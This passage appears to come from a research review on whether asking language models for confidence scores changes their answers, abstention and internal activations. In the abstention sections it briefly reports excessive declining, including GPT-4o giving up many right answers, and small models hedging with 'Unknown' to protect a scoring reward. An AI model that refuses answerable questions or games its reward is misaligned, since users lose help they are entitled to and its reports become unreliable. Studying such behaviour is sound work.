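| Base, long instructions | 0.405 | 0.405 | 0.569 | 0.617 |
| Base, one-line request | 0.413 | 0.405 | 0.596 | 0.617 |

None of the accuracy differences is statistically significant (p = 0.87, 0.99 and 0.62, from top to bottom). In the instruction-tuned models, no other measure changed significantly either. The base models gave their chosen options a significantly lower probability when the prompt asked for a score (p < 0.001 for both versions).

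For the base models, how the researchers asked for confidence mattered about as much as whether they asked. The long version of the request opened with a paragraph about the scoring scale, the answer format and what to do when unsure. The prompt without a request had no comparable paragraph. The one-line version is a fairer comparison because it only adds a question about the answer and its score after each problem. It lowered the average probability by 0.021, and switching to the long version lowered it by another 0.027.

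The probability a model gives its chosen answer can fall without changing the answer. For example, if the request moves the probabilities of two options from 0.62 and 0.38 to 0.57 and 0.43, the model still chooses the first. If the request evened out the probabilities like this on every question, the average would fall and every answer would stay the same. The averages are also consistent with the request favouring particular options, which would reverse some choices that had been nearly tied.

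### What the equal averages leave open

Zhang and colleagues compared each model's average accuracy on each task, which can hide changes to individual answers. Opposite effects on different models could also cancel out. They could settle this without running the models again by counting the questions on which a model's chosen option changed.

A non-significant difference does not show that the request has no effect. For the instruction-tuned models, the difference in normalized accuracy was −0.003 with a t-statistic of −0.17, which implies a standard error of roughly 0.018 and a 95% confidence interval from about −0.04 to +0.03. These estimates are approximate because the published figures are rounded. On four-option questions, the request could therefore have lowered these models' accuracy by three percentage points or raised it by more than two. Some experiments with people found that confidence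 ratings raised scores on a reasoning test by about one item in twelve, or eight points. An average effect of that size is unlikely in these models, but an effect of two points is possible and could change the order of two similar models on a benchmark.

The comparison may also make the request look better than it is. Each base-model prompt included two solved examples, and in the version with the request each example ended with a confidence score. Zhang and colleagues first tested different example scores with three models on three of the eight tasks, and found that the scores affected both accuracy and how well stated confidence tracked the token probabilities. Results tended to be better when the two scores were close but not identical. A very high example score pushed the models towards stating 8 to 10 for everything. The researchers then chose scores that did well on both measures, 5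 and 6 for the long version and 4 and 5 for the one-line version. The prompt without a request had no example scores to tune. Someone who picks example scores arbitrarily might therefore find that the request lowers accuracy.

The effect of the example scores is evidence that a detail of a confidence request can change a model's answers. The models got a different number of questions right depending on whether a solved example ended in "5" or "9", even though that score has no bearing on the right answer to the next question.

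The test also excludes the most plausible way a confidence request could improve answers, which is by making a model reason more carefully first. The models had to name an option immediately, and the instructions with the request ruled out explanations. Those instructions also told models to pick the closest option if they were unsure, so the test could not have detected a greater reluctance to answer.

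A smaller experiment in the same paper tested a commercial model, GPT-4.1 nano. Zhang and colleagues sampled 16 responses to each question and chose the final answer by vote, giving more weight to votes with higher stated confidence. Accuracy was 73.1% when the prompt asked only for an answer, 75.3% when it also asked for one of three confidence levels, and 78.3% when it asked for a confidence score from 0 to 10. The gain may come entirely from the weighting. Counting every vote equally under all three prompts would show whether the answers themselves had improved.

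Experiments on stronger models can miss the effect if every prompt includes the request. In *Look It Up*, Kale (2026) tested whether GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and two smaller models search the web only when they need to. One part of the test used 783 factual questions about events from before the models' training data ended. The prompt did not mention searching, so that the decision would depend on the model's assessment of what it knew, but it included a request for a confidence score from 0 to 1. GPT-5 made 801 searches, although it could answer 75.5% of the questions correctly without searching. The confidence request may have caused some of those searches, and only a run without it could show how many.

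### The request and the rest of the prompt

A confidence request usually comes with other changes to the prompt. The widely used template from Tian and colleagues also tells the model to give its best guess, keep it short, add no explanation and use fixed labels. If a researcher compares this template with a bare question, any of these instructions, rather than the confidence request, could cause a difference.

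Kim and Kang added the parts of this template one at a time. They took answers that five open-weight models had given under the full template and measured the probability each model assigned to the same answer after simpler prompts. They tested two labels in front of the answer, "Answer:" and "Guess:", on four sets of questions. The table shows the average token-probability score.

| Prompt before the answer | With "Answer:" | With "Guess:" |
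|---|---|---|
| Question alone | 0.185 | 0.229 |
| Instruction to give only a short guess | 0.562 | 0.582 |
| Full template without the probability request | 0.608 | 0.663 |
| Full template | 0.612 | 0.732 |

Most of the increase comes from the instruction to give only a short guess, probably because a chat model that receives a bare question often begins with a full sentence, which makes a two-word answer improbable. The probability request adds at most 0.07. Someone who compared only the top and bottom rows would see an increase of 0.43 or 0.50 and might attribute all of it to the probability request.

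The request also had little effect on how well the scores separated right answers from wrong ones, as measured by AUROC. With the "Guess:" label, replacing the bare question with an instruction to give a short guess raised the AUROC by 0.109, while adding the probability request changed it by −0.002 (95% interval −0.007 to 0.004). With the "Answer:" label, adding the request lowered the AUROC by 0.033. The models had produced these answers under the full template, so Kim and Kang repeated the test with answers produced under the short-guess instruction. The request again changed the AUROC by −0.002.

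This agrees with the small effects that Zhang and colleagues found. However, both results are averages across models, and one of Kim and Kang's models differed from the rest. In a multiple-choice version of their test, Kim and Kang compared a prompt that asked only for an option letter with one that asked for a letter and a probability. For four of the models, the calibration error of the token probabilities differed by at most 0.057 between the prompts. For Qwen3.5-9B, the newest Qwen model in the test, it differed by 0.343 on science questions and 0.148 on exam questions. The second prompt also placed the label "Guess:" before the letter, so the request for a probability may not be the only cause.

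A longer format also gives a model more ways to produce output that a program cannot read. When Kim and Kang asked for a whole number from 0 to 100 instead of a decimal, Llama 3 8B included the required "Probability:" label in only 26% of its outputs, while the other four models included it in at least 99%. On one set of questions, about a tenth of Ministral 3 8B's outputs were unusable, often because a long answer used up the 32-token limit before the model reached the probability. If researchers count such outputs as wrong, the confidence request will appear to lower accuracy, but if they drop them, the two conditions will no longer cover the same questions.

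The grading rule can also create a false effect. *An Analysis of Training-Free Self-Reported Confidence in Language Models* (2026) describes a test in which Claude Sonnet 5 and DeepSeek Flash answered 100 trivia questions. Graded by exact matching, their accuracy was 88% and 86%. A check found that the program had marked three correct answers from Claude and four from DeepSeek as wrong, and that one question had a disputed answer. Correcting for these problems raised accuracy to 91.9% and 90.9%. Kim and Kang found a larger gap. On three of their four sets of questions, accuracy averaged 49.3% when an answer only had to contain the reference answer or be contained in it, and 38.7% when the two had to match exactly. A prompt that makes answers shorter could therefore raise measured accuracy under exact matching, even if the model's answers are correct no more often than before.

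A better control than the bare question would keep the format of the confidence prompt and replace only the request for confidence. For example, the prompt could ask for the answer followed by the number of words in it. The model would still have to write a short answer and a number with the same labels, but the prompt would not call for it to assess whether the answer was right.

### Score first or answer first

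In the tests by Zhang and colleagues and by Kim and Kang, the model gave its answer before its confidence score. Asking for the score first might have a larger effect, because the model then generates its answer with the score already in its context. Developers can easily do this by accident. They often ask for output in JSON, a structured text format with named fields, and if the prompt lists "confidence" before "answer", the model usually writes the score first.

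Research on when to ask for a confidence score has mostly concerned the score's accuracy. In *Future Confidence Distillation in Large Language Models*, Kale asked models for a score before they answered and another afterwards. On mathematics problems, Claude Sonnet 4.6's earlier score was no better than chance at separating right answers from wrong ones (AUROC 0.50), while its later score reached 0.79. GPT-5.4 improved only from 0.72 to 0.75 on mathematics problems, and Claude fell from 0.77 to 0.70 on logic problems. Both scores referred to the same answer, so the experiment cannot show whether giving a score first changes the answer.

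The two requests differed in wording as well as timing. Before answering, the models had to think briefly about the complexity of the problem, the number of steps and the ways they might fail. Afterwards, they only had to estimate the probability that their answer was correct. The earlier score might have been better or worse with the simpler wording.

To test whether the order of the confidence and answer fields matters, a researcher would have to give the model the same instructions with the two fields swapped, then compare the answers question by question. If the answers differ, there are at least two possible reasons. The number itself may influence the answer; for example, a model that has just written "0.2" may pick a less obvious option. Or writing any text before the answer may change it. The researcher can distinguish between these by replacing "0.2" with "0.9" and seeing whether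 the answer changes.

For reasoning models, field order may matter less. A model that works through a problem before writing any JSON may already have settled on an answer, which it will mostly copy into the right field. The confidence request could still affect the reasoning. In *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness* (2026), the researchers avoided this by leaving confidence out of the original prompt. They told reasoning models to think step by step and answer. In a separate call, they showed the models the question, reasoning and answer, and asked how likely the answer was to be correct. The answers from the original prompt could serve as a control for comparison with a prompt that mentions confidence from the start.

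### How the score can change while the answer stays the same

Even if asking for confidence does not change a model's answers, the confidence scores may depend on how the prompt is worded. In *Calibration Is Not Enough*, Xia, Ulmer and colleagues (2026) measured how much confidence varies when a prompt is reworded without changing its meaning. They tested 11 models on four sets of factual questions, using ten versions of the instructions, such as "answer the question" and "provide an answer to the question". Their robustness measure is 1 minus the average standard deviation of the scores, so 1 means that rewording has no effect. Stated confidence scored 0.99 on science questions and 0.98 on questions about less well-known people and things, so it typically varied by only one or two percentage points.

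This measure compares scores only between versions that led to answers with the same meaning, so it doesn't show how often rewording changed the answer. A score can also be highly robust because it hardly varies at all, which makes the score little use for finding errors. When a model gave answers with different meanings to the same question, its stated confidence differed only slightly more than between answers with the same meaning, by an extra 0.03 on the science questions and 0.07 on the questions about less well-known people and things.

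More recent models also give fairly consistent scores when the request is worded differently, though the wordings are not interchangeable. In the web-search study, Kale asked GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 either to rate their confidence in the answer or to accompany the answer with a confidence score. Across 100 questions, the scores from the two wordings correlated at 0.84 to 0.88. But a correlation doesn't show whether one wording produces higher scores overall. If one wording added ten points to every score, the correlation would be 1, but a rule such as "check every answer below 80%" would flag different answers.

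The confidence scale can itself add calibration error. *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness* uses ten phrases from "No chance" to "Almost certain" and converts them to probabilities from 0.05 to 0.95. A model that was always right and always chose "Almost certain" would still have a calibration error of 0.05, while on a scale from 0 to 100 it could have had none by answering 100.

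Text unrelated to confidence can also change the scores. Zhang and colleagues put short remarks before the task for three models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. Some remarks praised the model ("You are a genius"), some criticized its previous answers, and some were irrelevant, such as one about discussing philosophy with a toaster.

| Text before the task | Average stated confidence (0 to 10) | Correlation with token probability |
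|---|---|---|
| None | 8.43 | 0.27 |
| Criticism | 8.61 | 0.15 |
| Praise | 8.81 | 0.13 |
| Irrelevant remark | 8.65 | 0.18 |

Praise, criticism and irrelevant remarks all raised the models' stated confidence and weakened its link with the token probabilities, and all these changes were statistically significant. Praise raised scores by 0.38 points, but irrelevant remarks raised them by 0.23, so the praise itself may account for only about 0.15. Criticism also raised confidence, which suggests that the models were reacting partly to the presence of extra text. An experiment on confidence requests therefore needs a comparison prompt with an equally long but irrelevant addition. Asking the models to make their scores reflect their token probabilities did not significantly change their stated confidence or its link with those probabilities.

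Stated confidence also depends on how the answer is worded. Kim and Kang gave models a finished answer to a trivia question and let them add only the probability. The models stated a probability 0.15 higher on average for the dataset's main form of the correct answer than for a correct alternative wording. The main form was usually closer to the models' own wording, matching their own correct answers 77% of the time, compared with 18% for the alternative. The models stated slightly less confidence in the alternative than in a wrong answer from another model (a difference of 0.019). A confidence request that only changes how a model phrases its answer could therefore also change its stated confidence.

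*Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* reports that models stated more confidence in an answer when it appeared as their own reply than when the same answer appeared in the user's message.

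## What a self-report question changes inside a model

A model can give the same answer with and without a confidence request and still process the two prompts differently. Researchers can check this in open-weight models, where they can read and alter the values the model calculates to produce each token. An internal difference would show that the confidence request changes the model's processing even when accuracy stays the same, but not that the change matters for the task.

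### Activations, probes and steering

A language model passes each token through a stack of layers, usually a few dozen. Each layer produces a list of numbers for the token, often several thousand, called its activations. Later layers can use these activations when processing that token and the ones after it. Each list can be treated as a point in a space with thousands of dimensions, and the difference between two lists as a direction in that space.

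A linear probe is a direction that goes with some property. To build one for happiness, researchers can have a model write some answers in a happy tone and others in a sad tone, average the activations for each group, and subtract one average from the other. For a new piece of text with activations h, the probe score is

h · v = h₁v₁ + h₂v₂ + … + hₙvₙ,

where v is the probe direction, scaled to a length of 1. A high score means that the activations resemble those behind the happy answers. It does not mean that the model feels happy, and it may reflect nothing more than tone.

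A successful probe shows that the activations contain some information, but the model may not use it. *The Knowing-Saying Gap* (2026) similarly notes that a probe can decode a model's state well without predicting its behaviour. Sometimes the information comes from the wording of the question. In *Measurement Validity and Representation Dynamics of Confidence Signals in Large Language Models*, Ghosh, Kumar and Garg (2026) trained probes to predict, before a model had written anything, whether it would answer a question consistently over ten attempts. In 12 of 24 combinations of model and question set, the probe at the earliest layer where it worked did no better than a simple classifier based only on which words the question contained.

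Steering tests whether the model uses a direction v. Researchers add αv to the activations h while the model runs, which raises the probe score from h · v to h · v + α if v has length 1. If the output then changes in the expected way, and changes more than it does with a random vector of the same length, the model probably uses information along v.

### Ratings of happiness, interest, focus and impulsivity

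Martorell and Bianchi (2026), in *Don't Ask*, used probes to study what happens when a model has to rate its own state. They tested eight instruction-tuned models from the Llama, Gemma and Qwen families, with 1 to 27 billion parameters. Each model had 100 ten-turn conversations with another model that played the user. After each reply, the researchers asked a question such as how happy the model was "right now, from 0 to 9". The questions covered happiness, interest, focus and impulsivity, and each state had its own probe.

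The researchers read each probe just before the model wrote its rating, and again at the same point in the original conversation, where the user's real next message stood in place of the question. The scores differed by a median of 3.1 standard deviations. In a normal distribution, about one value in 500 lies that far from the average. The question also made the scores more alike across conversations, typically reducing their spread to about a fifth of its size without the question.

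This effect depended little on whether the question was about feelings. Asking the model to rate the length of its previous reply also moved the scores by a median of 3.1 standard deviations. Questions about how formal the reply was, or how happy the user seemed, had similar effects. On average, all of these questions moved the scores towards sad, bored, distracted and impulsive. Testing only the happiness question could therefore have led a researcher to attribute the shift towards sadness to the subject of the question.

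The model was told to answer each of these questions with a single digit, whereas the user's real messages needed a reply of a few sentences. The shift may therefore come from the model preparing to write a number rather than from any self-assessment. This could be checked by asking the model how happy it is and letting it answer in a sentence, or by asking for a digit that requires no self-assessment, such as the number of days in a week.

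The ratings were more closely related to probe scores from after the question than to those from before it. In the table below, 0.33 means that a probe score one standard deviation higher went with a rating 0.33 standard deviations higher, after adjusting for changes over the conversation.

| State | Probe read over the reply before the question | Probe read after the question | Probe read at the same point without the question |
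|---|---|---|---|
| Wellbeing | 0.11 | 0.33 | 0.04 |
| Interest | 0.02 | 0.27 | −0.02 |
| Focus | 0.03 | 0.09 | 0.03 |
| Impulsivity | 0.03 | 0.09 | 0.01 |

Even after the question, the link between probe scores and ratings was weak. Across all models and states, the scores explained 8.4% of the variation in ratings, up from 1.0% before the question. Part of the increase may be circular, because the model produces its rating from the same activations that the probe reads after the question. Martorell and Bianchi acknowledge that the probe may be detecting the upcoming rating itself.

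Steering gave more direct evidence about where the ratings come from. Steering along a probe during both the conversation and the question moved the rating in the expected direction in 25 of 32 combinations of model and state. The researchers then steered Llama 3B during only part of the text. Steering before the question had almost no effect on three of the four ratings, although it greatly changed the probe scores. Steering from the question onwards produced 68% to 104% of the full effect. This model seems to have formed its rating mostly while it processed the question, so the rating is weak evidence of its state beforehand. But steering along random directions also moved ratings, and steering along the probe had a larger effect than all 20 random directions in only four of the eight cases they checked.

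The experiment cannot show whether rating itself changes what a model does next, because Martorell and Bianchi removed each question and rating before the conversation continued. Every later reply was therefore the same as if they had never asked. In ordinary use the exchange stays in the conversation, where it can affect later tokens. *DualStake* (2026) provides some evidence that it does, using a research agent that rates its confidence in the evidence after each search and its confidence in the answer at the end. When the researchers replaced activations at the earlier rating with the average from correctly answered questions, the final rating generally shifted more than when they used activations from a random question. The effect was weaker in a base model, and it concerns the final rating, not the answer.

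### Rating confidence and solving a problem in one prompt

In *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models*, Miao and Ungar (2026) studied models' confidence in their answers, using versions of Llama 3.1, Qwen2.5 and Mistral with 7 or 8 billion parameters. One of their prompts asked a model to rate its confidence that it could solve a problem, without solving it. Another asked it to rate its confidence and then solve the problem step by step.

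For each prompt, they calculated two directions. The confidence direction runs from the average activations when the model stated low confidence to the average when it stated high confidence. The accuracy direction runs in the same way from low-accuracy cases to high-accuracy ones. They compared the two directions by cosine similarity, which for directions a and b is

cos(a, b) = (a · b) / (|a| |b|),

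where |a| is the length of a. It is 1 when the directions are the same, 0 when they are at right angles and −1 when they are opposite. If both have a length of 1, it is also the amount by which one step along the confidence direction changes the score on the accuracy direction.

In Qwen2.5-7B before instruction tuning, the similarity rose to +0.26 at layer 21 with the confidence-only prompt, but with the joint prompt it was negative at every layer and reached −0.63 at layer 15. Under the joint prompt, the activations associated with high stated confidence therefore pointed away from those associated with correct answers. The two figures come from different layers, so the change at any one layer was probably smaller than the difference between them.

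Miao and Ungar call this the "reasoning contamination effect" and suggest that solving the problem interferes with judging it. However, they read the activations at the last token of the prompt, before the model had written any reasoning. The change therefore came from the instructions, perhaps because the model was preparing to solve the problem.

The comparison also does not test reactivity, which is the effect of adding a confidence question to a problem-solving task. It shows the effect of adding a problem-solving task to a confidence question. Miao and Ungar also used a third prompt that asked only for a solution, but they do not report whether the models solved more problems with it than with the joint prompt.

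The cosine similarity between the confidence and accuracy directions can change while accuracy stays the same. Suppose a model solves the same six problems out of ten with either prompt. The two directions will tend to agree if it states high confidence mainly on those six, and to oppose each other if it does so mainly on the other four. Accuracy is 60% in both cases, and only the usefulness of the confidence score differs. The similarity also depends on how researchers calculate the directions. When Miao and Ungar fitted probes by regression, using separate prompts that asked only for confidence or only for a solution, the similarity stayed below 0.04 at every layer.

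They do report one effect on accuracy. When they steered stated confidence under the joint prompt, accuracy fell further the more they changed the confidence, though they give no figures. This shows that stating confidence and answering can interfere with each other, but it doesn't show that asking about confidence makes them do so, because steering forces a change on the model that a question may never produce. The interference also doesn't seem to happen everywhere. In *Unsure but Certain* (2026), steering changed how strongly a diffusion language model endorsed its own answers to mathematics problems, but when the model generated the answers again under the same steering, accuracy did not change significantly (p = 0.33).

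Having a model solve problems and state its confidence in separate runs avoids the interference. Miao and Ungar did this, using a probe to estimate how likely the model was to solve each problem and steering its stated confidence towards that estimate. On mathematics problems, this reduced Qwen's calibration error from 36.0 to 10.7 percentage points and Mistral's from 35.1 to 3.3. *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* (2026) similarly found that probes could recover a well-calibrated confidence signal from a forecasting model, even though the model's stated probabilities distorted that signal.

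### Whether confidence exists before the question

Asking a model for its confidence might make it evaluate its answer for the first time, or might only make it report an evaluation it had already made. In the second case, the question would change less inside the model. *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence* tests these two possibilities, mainly in Gemma 3 27B on trivia questions.

The prompt contained a question, the model's earlier answer, a line break, and then a request to rate the answer, in that order. Activations at the line break cannot reflect the request because they depend only on the text up to that point. If changing them alters the rating, the model must have begun to evaluate the answer before reaching the request.

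The researchers intervened in several ways:

- **Steering.** They calculated a direction from 25 answers that the model had rated "Almost certain" and 25 that it had rated "No chance". Adding it at the line break raised the later rating and subtracting it lowered the rating, while doing the same one token later had no effect. A usable confidence signal therefore exists before the request, and the request does not have to create it.
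- **Swapping.** They replaced the activations at the line break with those from another question. The rating moved towards the rating of that other question, beyond the disruption caused by swapping between two questions with similar ratings. The signal therefore carries confidence as well as the content of a particular answer.
- **Restoring.** They replaced the answer's tokens with averages, which made the rating collapse to the lowest level, and then restored the original activations at the line break alone. At layer 25 this recovered 24% of the lost confidence. Much of the rating must depend on other positions or layers, which leaves room for the question to contribute something of its own.
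- **Removing.** They replaced the activations at the line break with an average over many questions. This disrupted the ratings only partly, so the model has other routes to a rating.
- **Blocking.** They stopped the model from looking back directly at the question and answer at the point where it writes the rating. About 10% of ratings changed, no more than when they blocked an irrelevant token. With a very short prompt, blocking its view of the line break changed about 21%. The model therefore seems to retrieve an earlier evaluation instead of assessing the answer afresh.

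These results make it less likely that a confidence question triggers a new evaluation, but they do not rule out reactivity. A request for confidence at the start of a prompt could change how the model answers, and the model would then evaluate the changed answer in the usual way. The stored signal forms only after the answer, so it cannot have changed that answer, but it could affect what the model does later. *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness* found that activations after the answer predict whether a model will later withdraw it.

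The experiment also lacks a no-question control. Gemma had originally answered under a prompt that began with confidence instructions, which may have influenced its answers. The researchers avoided this with Magistral Small, a reasoning model, by using a prompt that didn't mention confidence. Restoring and swapping activations also worked in Magistral, but removing the signal at the line break had no effect. Information about confidence had built up throughout the model's reasoning, so in a reasoning model it may be available early enough to influence the final answer.

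The prompt and answer format affect the confidence a model reports, so the model isn't simply reading out one stored number. When Gemma rated the same answers under the original prompt and again under the later one, the two sets of ratings correlated at only 0.63. In five small Qwen2.5 models, Ghosh and colleagues found a correlation of just 0.13 between scores from 0 to 100 and a choice of five labels, though nearly nine in ten of those scores were 90 or higher, which left little variation to correlate.

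A model's confidence in an answer exists before the question about it, while ratings of happiness seem to form during the question. One possible reason is that judging an answer helps a model predict text, since a correction often follows a mistake. Tracking its own happiness would seldom be as useful.

### From internal changes to behaviour

Whether an internal shift changes an answer depends on its direction as well as its size. In simplified form, a model's last layer gives each possible next token a score w · h, where h is the list of activations and w is a list of weights for that token. Token A beats token B when (w_A − w_B) · h is positive. If a question shifts the activations by d, this lead changes by

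(w_A − w_B) · d.

A shift at right angles to w_A − w_B leaves A's lead over B unchanged, however large the shift is, while a small shift that favours B can reverse a narrow lead. Later layers process changes made in earlier ones, so researchers have to run the model to learn the effect of those changes. A displacement of 3.1 standard deviations is large compared with the normal variation in a probe score, but it does not measure how many answers would change. An unchanged probe score rules out movement only along the probe's direction, which is one of thousands.

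Some internal changes affect only the reported confidence. Zhao, He and colleagues (2026), in *Wired for Overconfidence*, had two 3-billion-parameter models answer a question and then rate their confidence in a separate step. They traced inflated ratings to a small set of components, mostly in the middle and later layers. Steering ten of these components in Qwen2.5-3B reduced calibration error on one set of questions from 0.49 to 0.11. The answers were already fixed, so the improvement came from changes in the ratings.

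To test whether an internal shift affects behaviour, a researcher would first have to find answers that change when she adds the self-report question and leaves it in the context. For each one, she could rerun the model with the question still there and cancel only the shift along the probe direction. If the original answer came back, that shift probably helped cause the change. If the new answer remained, the probe had picked up a side effect of asking.

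## Confidence requests when a model may decline to answer

A model that may say "I don't know" has to choose a best guess and then decide whether to give it. A confidence request could change that decision without changing the guess. The tests that found almost no effect on accuracy could not have detected this, because they required the models to answer every question.

### When declining is the better choice

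Zong, Li and colleagues (2026), in *I-CALM*, studied this decision by announcing points in the prompt. A correct answer earns 1 point, a wrong one loses 1, and "I don't know" earns 0.4. If p is the chance that the best guess is right, answering earns on average

p − (1 − p) = 2p − 1,

which is more than 0.4 only when p is above 0.7. A model with a 60% chance of being right averages 0.2 points by answering, so it should decline. With an 80% chance it averages 0.6, so it should answer. More generally, if a correct answer earns a, a wrong one loses b and declining earns d, answering is better when

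p > (b + d) / (a + b).

These points exist only in the prompt, so unlike training rewards they never change the model's weights.

A model that declines because p is below 0.7 isn't hedging, because its stated confidence earns no second reward that declining could protect. Declining at p = 0.8 under the same payoffs is too cautious, but it isn't hedging either. The small models that learned to write "Unknown" under a heavy Brier penalty did have a second reward to protect.

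### Removing the request from the prompt

The I-CALM prompt states the payoffs, requests confidence as a decimal between 0 and 1, and lists five general principles, such as "Always tell the truth" and "Do not make assumptions without evidence". If the model says "I don't know", it must still give its best guess in the same response. The researchers grade these guesses too, to check whether the withheld answers would have been wrong.

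They measure how well a model chooses what to withhold by

J = (share of wrong guesses withheld) − (share of right guesses withheld).

J is 1 if the model withholds every wrong guess and no right ones, and 0 if it withholds both at the same rate, as it would by declining at random. With the full prompt, GPT-5 mini withheld 63.6% of its wrong guesses and 19.2% of its right ones, so J was 0.44.

Zong and colleagues then removed one part of the prompt at a time. They used PopQA, a set of 14,267 factual questions, many of them about obscure people and things.

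| Prompt | Coverage | Error rate among given answers | J |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full prompt | 0.56 | 0.36 | 0.44 |
| Without payoffs | 0.76 | 0.43 | 0.33 |
| Without the confidence request | 0.25 | 0.26 | 0.30 |
| Without principles | 0.69 | 0.42 | 0.38 |

GPT-5 mini answered fewer than half as many questions without the confidence request as with it. For every 100 questions, it gave about 18 fewer right answers and 14 fewer wrong ones. Its best guesses were about equally accurate in both cases. The rounded figures imply that roughly 56% were wrong without the request and 55% with it. Individual guesses may have changed, but the request mainly affected whether the model answered.

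Zong and colleagues conclude that the request prevents excessive abstention, but GPT-5 mini scored better without it under the announced scoring rule. The model averaged 0.34 points per question with the full prompt, less than the 0.40 it would have earned by declining every time, and about 0.42 without the request. Only 64% of its answers were right with the full prompt, and answering scores better than declining only when accuracy is above 70%. The request therefore led the model to answer more often than the scoring rule justified, although someone who mainly wants correct answers might still prefer the result.

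J may have fallen because the model became worse at telling its right guesses from its wrong ones, or because of a change in how readily it declines. A model that ranks its guesses well but declines nearly all of them has a J close to 0, because it withholds almost every right guess along with the wrong ones. Comparing the two prompts at the same coverage would separate these explanations.

It is not clear why the request made the model answer more often. The confidence score can't have informed the decision, because the prompt puts the answer before the score and the researchers had set GPT-5 mini to reason as little as possible. The request may give the model another way to express doubt. Instead of declining, it can answer and state a confidence of 0.3. When the prompt asked for confidence but offered no points for declining, GPT-5 mini did give many wrong answers with low or medium confidence.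 The formatting may also matter, since the request adds fields and instructions for filling them in.

This ablation covers one model and one set of questions, and every prompt included the payoffs and principles. It is also somewhat unclear which model was tested, because the paper's appendix lists GPT-5 mini under the identifier for GPT-5.5. In the tests on other models, every prompt that announced payoffs also asked for confidence, so those tests cannot separate the effect of asking for confidence from the effect of announcing payoffs.

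Zong and colleagues came close to testing the effect of the confidence request alone. One of their comparison prompts lets the model answer "I don't know", and another is the same but also asks for its confidence. However, they report results for the second prompt only after replacing the model's own decisions about whether to answer with a cut-off on its stated confidence, so the results don't show what share of questions the model chose to answer. The closest available comparison adds payoffs as well as the confidence request.

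| Model | Coverage when the prompt permits "I don't know" | Coverage with the confidence request and payoffs added |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini | 29.0% | 68.9% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 70.4% | 83.9% |
| Llama 3 8B | 0.2% | 77.5% |

All three models answered more questions with the additions, even though the payoffs included 0.4 points for declining. This fits the ablation, but mentioning a point for each correct answer may also have encouraged them to answer.

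### Declining without a confidence question

Models can use confidence to decide whether to answer even when nobody asks them to state it. *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* tested this with GPT-4o, Gemma 3 27B, DeepSeek 671B and Qwen 80B on 1,000 factual questions with four options each. In the first phase, the models had to choose an option, and the researchers used the probability of that choice to measure confidence. They first rescaled the probabilities to better match accuracy, using a separate set of questions to set the scaling. In the second phase, the models saw the same questions with a fifth option for declining. Both prompts asked only for the number of an option and did not mention confidence.

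GPT-4o declined 56.6% of the questions. Its confidence from the first phase predicted which ones far better than the difficulty of the question or how easily relevant information could be found on Wikipedia. The researchers describe the decision with a curve of the form

P(decline) = 1 / (1 + e^((C − T)/s)),

where C is the model's confidence, T is the level at which it is equally likely to answer or decline, and s sets how gradual the change is. For GPT-4o, T was about 77% and s about 20 percentage points, so at a confidence of 57% it would decline roughly 73% of the time. T was about 74% for DeepSeek and 38% for Gemma.

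GPT-4o's caution raised its accuracy on the questions it answered from 63.7% to 69.1%, but it gave 337 fewer right answers and only 229 fewer wrong ones. That trade is worthwhile only if a wrong answer does at least about one and a half times as much harm as a right answer does good. The prompt probably encouraged this caution, since it included a false warning that some questions might have no correct option and the phrase "better to be safe than sorry".

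The third phase tested whether confidence causes the decision to answer or decline. The researchers steered Gemma's activations along a direction that separated confident cases from unconfident ones, using 500 of the questions. Averaged over layers 30 to 40, Gemma declined 66.5% of the questions under the strongest push towards low confidence and 7.0% under the strongest push towards high confidence. Accuracy on the questions it answered fell from 59.2% to 53.7% as it answered more questions. A statistical analysis attributed 67% of the effect to probability moving between the decline option and the real answers, and 26% to a change in how the model acted on a given level of confidence.

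This is strong evidence that the direction controls abstention, but weaker evidence that it represents confidence in general. The researchers chose the confident and unconfident cases by how far the probability of the best answer exceeded the probability of declining. The direction may therefore partly encode a preference for the decline option. If so, the way the cases were chosen would almost guarantee that steering along the direction changes abstention.

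None of these three phases required the model to state its confidence while it decided. The researchers collected stated confidence in a separate run, so it could not influence the choices. Stated confidence helped predict which questions all four models declined, even after the researchers controlled for token probabilities, but it was worse than those probabilities at separating right answers from wrong ones.

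In *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness*, models answered a question, rated their confidence in a separate call, and later decided whether to show the answer to a user or replace it with "I don't know". Across eight combinations of non-reasoning model and question set, the ratings predicted that decision better than they predicted whether the answer was correct, with an AUROC typically 0.13 higher. For token probabilities, the typical difference was only 0.02. Stated confidence may therefore be a better guide to whether a model will keep its answer than to whether the answer is right.

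A model can therefore use its confidence to decide whether to answer without being asked to report it. A confidence request could still change the decision by altering C, T or s. In the I-CALM ablation, GPT-5 mini gave many more answers while its best guesses stayed about as accurate, which looks most like a lower T. Adding only a confidence request to the prompt from the second phase would test this directly.

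### Confidence targets and announced penalties

Some researchers want to set the threshold deliberately. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, argue that ordinary benchmarks encourage guessing because they give little or no credit for admitting uncertainty. They propose stating an explicit confidence target in a benchmark's instructions, an idea that Zong and colleagues cite as close to their own payoffs. If a correct answer earns 1 point, declining earns 0 and a wrong answer loses λ, answering pays when p is above λ/(1 + λ). To make a target of t the best threshold, the benchmark should therefore deduct

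λ = t / (1 − t)

for each wrong answer. A target of 75% needs a penalty of 3, and a target of 90% needs a penalty of 9.

The fourth phase of *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* tested targets of this kind without penalties. The prompt told models to rate their confidence without stating it, answer if it was above a given threshold, and otherwise choose a fifth option that meant asking an all-knowing model for advice. As the threshold rose from 0% to 100%, the models declined more often, but they did not follow the instruction exactly. A model with 80% confidence should answer until the threshold reaches 80%, but at that confidence GPT-4o was as likely to decline as to answer at a threshold of about 46%, Gemma at 54% and DeepSeek at 76%.

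The wording of the prompt also made a large difference. With the prompt that worked for GPT-4o, Gemma declined less than 5% of the time until the threshold reached 80%. The researchers then tried 20 paraphrases, 13 of which led Gemma to decline more than 80% of questions at a threshold of 100%. They used the most effective one for their main results. Gemma's results therefore show that it can follow a threshold, but they probably overstate how well it would follow an arbitrary instruction.

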